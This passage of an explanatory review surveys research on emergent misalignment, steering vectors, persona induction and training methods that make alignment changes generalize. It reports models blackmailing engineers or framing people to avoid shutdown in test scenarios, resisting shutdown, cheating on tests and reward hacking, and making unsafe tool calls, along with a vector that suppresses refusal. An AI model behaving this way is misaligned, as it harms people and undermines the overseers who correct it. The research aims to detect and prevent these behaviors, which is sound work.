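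In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which use such directions to predict and control these shifts. The one for "evil" is an ordinary steering vector, made by contrasting an instruction to be evil with an instruction to be kind. Adding or subtracting the vector, while the model answers or during fine-tuning, changes how misaligned the model becomes. Developers can also use the vector to screen data before training, by measuring how much further the sample answers lie along it than the answers the model would have given. If the average difference is large, training will probably push the model toward the trait, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

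This requires knowing which trait to look for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that is to tell from reading the data. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and answers, each of which causes one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers were right in 63% of trials when asked to identify a behavior the data would cause, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Guessing would give 50%. The search deliberately favored datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so these figures don't apply to ordinary data. But the problem also occurs in practice, and the paper cites Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset used in training Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model less honest,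 which came to light only after release.

Some evidence also counts against a single, consistent evil persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. Asking a model about itself is therefore not a reliable test of whether it is misaligned.

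### Steering can have the same effect

Steering vectors, like fine-tuning, can cause broad misalignment. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky optimized vectors to make Qwen2.5-Coder-14B write a single piece of malicious code, such as a command that deletes every file on a server. The steered model often refused, so he added another vector to suppress refusal. With both vectors, the model gave far more harmful answers to the eight open-ended questions than with the refusal-suppressing vector alone. In 100 answers about ruling the world, the word "suppress" appeared between 3 and 19 times, depending on the vector, and never without one.

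A single example was enough to cause misalignment, perhaps because a fixed vector has little capacity to memorize the example's details. But the vectors did not make every answer misaligned, even at higher strengths, where the misalignment became narrower and the model wrote about hacking instead of tyranny. Dunefsky speculates that the user's question still shapes the answer when the vector is weak, so only the vector's general "misaligned" component has an effect, while a strong vector overrides the question.

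*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* takes its vectors from fine-tuned models instead. The researchers ran a model before and after training it on insecure code, averaged the difference in activations, and added the average to the original model's activations. The table shows how often three models gave coherent, harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
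|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors made in the same way from secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm comes from what was learned from the insecure code. However, these tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which Betley and colleagues distinguish from emergent misalignment. The tests show that the steering damaged safety in many areas, but they are weaker evidence that the model behaves badly when users ask harmless questions.

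### Prompts can have the same effect

Placing examples of insecure code in the prompt did not reproduce emergent misalignment in the first experiments, but later experiments succeeded with other material. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers containing details that match Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. With about six of these in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, it nearly always did, and its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100.

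The size of the drop depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because many of them gave the persona little chance to show. GPT-4.1 also adopted the identity but stayed better aligned. Prompts containing bird names, German city names or Israeli dishes had almost no effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a persona that is already strong from pretraining, whereas fine-tuning can also strengthen a weaker one.

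How a prompt presents harmful text also affects how broadly a model misbehaves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice, either as worked examples, with each answer following its question, or as documents to consult. The rate of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions was below 1% with documents and 30 percentage points higher with worked examples. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate with documents to 68%. When the prompt presented the advice as a log of the assistant's past answers, the rate was 3.9% without that instruction and 52.3% with it. The model seems to have adopted the harmful behavior only when the prompt presented it as a pattern to continue. Several other leading models showed no difference between worked examples and documents, so the result doesn't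 apply to models in general.

Steering, fine-tuning and prompts can therefore all cause broad unintended changes, and Huang and colleagues' edits to moral choices suggest that model editing can too. The methods differ in how easily a developer can undo the damage. Removing a prompt or vector ends its effect, but a fine-tuned persona can become hard to remove. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. Those answers recovered about 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

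### Is it really emergent?

Several replies in 2026 accept that emergent misalignment occurs but dispute how mysterious, uniform or widespread it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it is ordinary generalization, strongest near the training data. They selected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to receive more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

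Distance from the training data predicts the answer to any one prompt less well than this result suggests, because the result averages prompts in groups of up to 20. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the pattern may reflect how much freedom a prompt allows. The result makes the spillover more predictable, but a prompt can be close by this measure and still concern an unrelated subject.

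In a more direct experiment on format, they rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, changing the format roughly halved the rate of misalignment. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, which may be part of the reason advice datasets look more dangerous.

Li and colleagues also question whether all misaligned models share one direction. Soligo and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions from different datasets. Li and colleagues confirmed high similarity between directions from datasets in advice or chat format, but in OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to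 15.3%. A developer who relied on one universal direction could therefore make a model more misaligned.

Other replies concern measurement. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found that even harmless datasets appeared to cause emergent misalignment in a small Qwen model under the usual scoring. After reading the answers, they concluded that the scoring counts several kinds of response that aren't emergent. Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment but did not consistently find the sudden turn in the LoRA weights that earlier work had linked to its onset. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that studies of this kind need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulatory decisions on them.

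Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that addresses some of these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated the increase as a share of the largest possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

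The table shows averages for five of the models. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average Δ | General ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible, although Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable models. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to the method, because LoRA reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral's high score may be partly due to general damage, since the model also became less capable. Each combination had only one training run, so chance could also explain some of these differences.

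Loss of ability can't explain everything, because Llama and Qwen3-8B changed considerably while their general ability hardly changed. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so the cause was the content of the bad answers, not fine-tuning in general.

The usual eight questions gave a fair estimate of how much a model had changed but did not show which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but their discrimination measure rose by 0.18.

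### Too little and too much from the same data

Training on a small dataset can fail to teach the intended behavior in new situations and still change something else. Both problems come from underspecification. The examples fit more than one explanation, and the model may learn one that is too narrow in one respect and too broad in another.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show how other data in the training set can affect which explanation of the examples a model learns. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird name, all from a user called Michael and answered with an old name. When Michael then asked about other subjects, only 8.1% of the answers sounded like the 19th century. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while other users rarely got such answers.

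A simplified version of their explanation treats the old-fashioned style as a sum of two contributions, one from the task of naming birds and one from the name Michael:

style = 3a + b

The weight a is for the task and b is for the name, and a is multiplied by 3 because the task is the more prominent feature in this example. Both features are present in all of the original 600 examples, so any weights with 3a + b = 1 fit. If training leads to the smallest weights that fit, measured by a² + b², then a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then contributes 0.9 and the name 0.1, so Michael gets an almost modern answer when he asks about something else. The added examples contain the task without the name and have a modern style, which requires 3a = 0. The weight b must then be 1, so the name alone is enough to produce the style of the original examples.

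The same can happen with harmful data. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, under an instruction that told it only to pass the test. After training, 6.7% of its answers to open-ended questions under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before. When they mixed in honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the test-passing instruction and did not change under the ordinary one. Mixing in good data can therefore make a model misbehave when a particular cue is present, a form of the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues described. Checking each dataset separately wouldn't reveal this, because the effect depends on the combination.

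Training context also affects how far a behavior spreads. In an experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained a model to respond under a special prompt much as it does by default, then taught it new behaviors under that prompt. The behaviors spread more widely in all nine conditions than they did without the first step. A developer who teaches a behavior in the assistant's ordinary voice may therefore make it spread further, but any unwanted trait in the same examples would probably spread further too.

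The 20 medical examples could change too little of the behavior the developer wanted to change while also changing behavior she never considered. The assistant might learn to admit uncertainty only about medicine and remain overconfident about law. The same examples might also teach it to lack confidence in general, so that it gives in when a user insists that 5 plus 8 is 12. Testing it on more legal questions would reveal the overconfidence about law but not the tendency to give in.

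## What makes an alignment change hold in new situations?

The leading AI companies have the same problem as the developer with 20 medical examples, though they have more data. They can't write an example for every situation in which their models will be used, so they need training that also works in situations the examples don't cover. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published experiments on how to do this. They tested their models in chat and on *agentic* tasks, in which a model acts on its own through tools such as email or a command line.

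### Training on examples close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on the main score, which averages three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

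The researchers first trained on scenarios like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, which reduced misbehavior only to 15%.

Next they kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers by giving the model an extra instruction while it generated them, such as to think carefully about its role and act openly within society's rules. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well, but it now explained its ethical reasons more often instead of simply ignoring the unethical option.

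A third dataset, called "difficult advice", looked much less like the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be able to do without human approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
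| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result with about 1/28 as many tokens. That is only about 1,000 conversations, if they were as long as the test-like ones. The model trained on advice also did better on a held-out automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehavior.

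The quality of the answers seems to have mattered most. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Misbehavior was 19% without this step, compared with 2% without an earlier step that improved the users' questions.

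These results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because rewriting an answer can also change its judgment and tone. The advice data also resembled the tests more than its format suggests. The researchers generated it starting from a summary of the failure they wanted to fix, and the users in the data could often get what they wanted by breaking norms or evading oversight.

### How training can spoil a test

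Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

A blackmail test is useful mainly as a sample of how a model behaves when it can gain from acting badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of blackmail scenarios and in 20% of many other tempting situations that nobody tests. The test result gives the developer reason to suspect the wider problem. If she then trains on blackmail scenarios and the model learns only not to blackmail, the rate on the test may fall to 1% while the rate everywhere else stays at 20%, and she can no longer detect the wider problem from the test.

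An improvement on a test is better evidence of a broad change when the training data is unlike the test. If a model blackmails less often after training on advice, for example, it can't simply have learned the right response to blackmail scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak.

### From chat to tools

Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of tool use in this data caused most of the failure. They argue that when safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

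In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on training tasks and became misaligned in other ways at about the same time. After safety training on chat alone, the models still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap between chat and tools directly. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in one version for plain chat and others for a model with tools, such as one that places trades or changes grades. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required approval. Their main measure was

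D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Depending on the model, D ranged from 10% to 52%. The table shows how it changed when the system prompt included safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat, all system prompts | D, neutral system prompt | D, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
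| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low figures are partly misleading because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap in all five models.

In four of the models, the refusal direction was less active when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A weak refusal signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

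Refusal training in chat can carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on written refusals alone reduced how often models started using a tool for a harmful request, by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. But the method did not transfer cleanly to every model, and the experiment used only one training run per model.

Developers can narrow the gap without writing agentic examples. Kutasov and colleagues took safety exercises used in reinforcement learning and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Behavior on the agentic tests then improved faster during training. They call the reduction in misbehavior substantial in their introduction, while in their results section they describe a small but significant gain, so the smaller claim seems safer.

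### Documents that change what examples teach

Developers can also influence which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples by first training it on explanatory documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this during *midtraining*, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents discuss a model spec, which is a developer's written description of how a model should behave, and the reasons for it, much as SDF documents discuss an implanted fact.

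Their first experiment used cheese preferences. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

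The cheese conversations fit both explanations, just as the 20 medical examples fit several rules. In terms of Betley and colleagues' Bayesian account, the conversations raise the probability of both values about equally, so the result depends on which value the documents made more probable beforehand.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic tests in which a model acts as a company's email agent and comes across information that it may be replaced. Their spec included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on single-exchange chats that followed the spec. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on the documents alone or the chats alone left misbehavior much higher. Fine-tuning on chats that also included written reasoning,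 but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

Models already trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach comparable results, across fine-tuning sets of 1,250 to 80,000 chats. With the largest sets, however, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents if the chats included reasoning.

To test whether reasons matter more than detail, the researchers compared three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third added subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions improved behavior, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

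### Where the effect of documents faded

OpenAI's results were much less encouraging. Its researchers started from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of the training text was generated documents about AIs facing dilemmas. When the AIs in these documents behaved well, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% of two-option test questions, compared with 45% without the documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues had built the documents around those questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions they had left out.

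In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training.

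On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The three copies' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behave.

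The studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Agentic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens on fictional AIs in dilemmas | Reasoning, no safety training | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens on the model's own spec and its reasons | Chats that follow the spec | 68% to 5%; 54% to 7% |
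| Kutasov and colleagues | Over 300 million tokens on Claude's constitution, with some stories | Generic chats | Blackmail fell from over 60% to 25% |

OpenAI used eight times as much text as Li and colleagues, so the amount of text can't be the reason. The training that followed the documents probably matters more. Li and colleagues followed theirs with demonstrations of the same principles, and the documents did much less without them. OpenAI's experiment most resembles the condition without demonstrations. Li and colleagues also explain in an online discussion of *Model spec midtraining* that they added their documents to models that could already hold a conversation, whereas OpenAI's model had not yet had any post-training. Li and colleagues' spec also covered fear of replacement, which was the subject of their agentic tests.

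The content of the documents probably matters too. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with generic chats, and the documents still reduced blackmail. Those documents mostly describe what Claude values, while OpenAI's describe what various fictional AIs did. In a separate experiment, the benefit of Anthropic's documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so it supported the change.

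Later training on unrelated data can erase the benefit of an alignment change. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% for a model fine-tuned on instructions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash to keep certain traits under pressure and in agentic tasks. Fine-tuning it on single-exchange chats improved its results on all four safety tests, which included five-turn conversations with an adversarial auditor. Training it on documents beforehand improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from chats. But early document-trained models could list the intended traits without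 reliably showing them in conversation.

### Rewarding good behavior

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) generated realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation was designed to test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

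The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the project, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, a model trained only on conversations about health still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This broad improvement from narrow training is the reverse of emergent misalignment. The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers used the conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests.

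Greater caution explains some of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But when the researchers compared only requests that both models answered, the trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user conversations, though by only 3.6 points on average. Users may therefore notice less improvement than the larger gains elsewhere suggest.

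The researchers also fine-tuned the trained model on bad medical advice. It became worse at medicine, but the damage spread less than in a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning. On three general alignment tests, its score fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. But as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

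### Lessons for small datasets

None of these experiments used as few as 20 examples, so they don't show how well the medical developer's edit will generalize. The advice data probably contained at least several hundred conversations, and the smallest fine-tuning set in *Model Spec Midtraining* had 1,250 examples, in addition to the documents. OpenAI's conversations were a small share of a very large training run. Still, she can apply several of the lessons with little effort.

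She should start by including the reasons for doubt in the answers. Training on "I'm not sure about this dose" could teach the model to hedge only about doses. Adding "few studies cover this combination, and a wrong guess could hurt you" connects the doubt to weak evidence and the risk of serious mistakes, which also occur in law and engineering. She could draft each answer, have a strong model critique it against a one-page description of the rule, and then rewrite it. Google DeepMind recommends spending a limited budget on this step.

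She should also vary the examples. Five examples each from medicine, law, coding and history would eliminate more of the unintended rules than 20 from medicine. Some could be long conversations, others could include tools the assistant doesn't need, and others could be in different languages.

Variety in topic and format isn't enough if every example calls for the same response. A Google DeepMind team wrote training examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". This is another reason to include questions that the assistant can answer with confidence. The training set should also include ordinary conversations that have nothing to do with uncertainty.

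A large set of generated documents is less suitable for her. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks on midtraining without positive results and often damaged the model's abilities. Describing the rule in the system prompt would be easier to try, although these studies did not test this as a substitute.

### A test before release

Before releasing the assistant, the developer can reuse the tests suggested earlier for the 20 medical examples, which cover new topics, tools, other languages and push-back from users. She will learn most by changing one of these at a time. For example, she could ask the same question by itself, at the end of a long conversation and as part of a task with tools, much as Gupta and colleagues matched their requests. Tests of push-back need several exchanges, because the model must first answer and then respond to the user's objection.

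A developer who edits how an assistant handles uncertainty should run the same tests on the unedited assistant, to check which behavior was already there. She should also test for spillover into behavior she didn't mean to change, though common sense may not tell her where to look. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behavior changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45), but left much unexplained. Her spillover tests should therefore include behavior that seems unrelated to uncertainty, such as refusing dangerous requests.

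A developer testing an edit should divide her tests into two sets. She can use the first as often as she likes while improving the edit. The second should contain whole topics and formats missing from both the training data and the first set, and she should run it once, at the end. Suppose every version of her edit fails 1% of the time, so each has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If she tries 14 versions and runs 300 new trials on each, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 50%, even though none is better than the others. If she fixes the failures she finds and tests again on the same questions, the score is even less informative because she has fitted the edit to those questions, just as training on blackmail scenarios makes a blackmail test less informative.

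Now suppose the final version passes 300 independent trials in the untouched set. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations.

The calculation requires independent trials. If the 300 questions are rewordings of ten situations, and the assistant treats all versions of a situation alike, she effectively has only ten trials, and the bound rises to about 26%. If she spreads 300 independent trials evenly over ten conditions, the bound for the whole mixture is still 1%, but the bound for any single condition is about 9.5% because each has only 30 trials.

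The bound also applies only to the kind of conversation she sampled. Suppose all 300 trials were chats, but a tenth of real use involves tools and the assistant fails in half of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5%, and testing more chats would not reveal this. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the same point in a formal theory of learning from a limited set of requirements. In that theory, any guarantee about untested requirements depends on assumptions connecting them to the tested ones. To apply her 1% bound to tool use, the developer would have to assume that the assistant behaves the same way there as in chat. Gupta and colleagues found that this assumption was often false for refusals.
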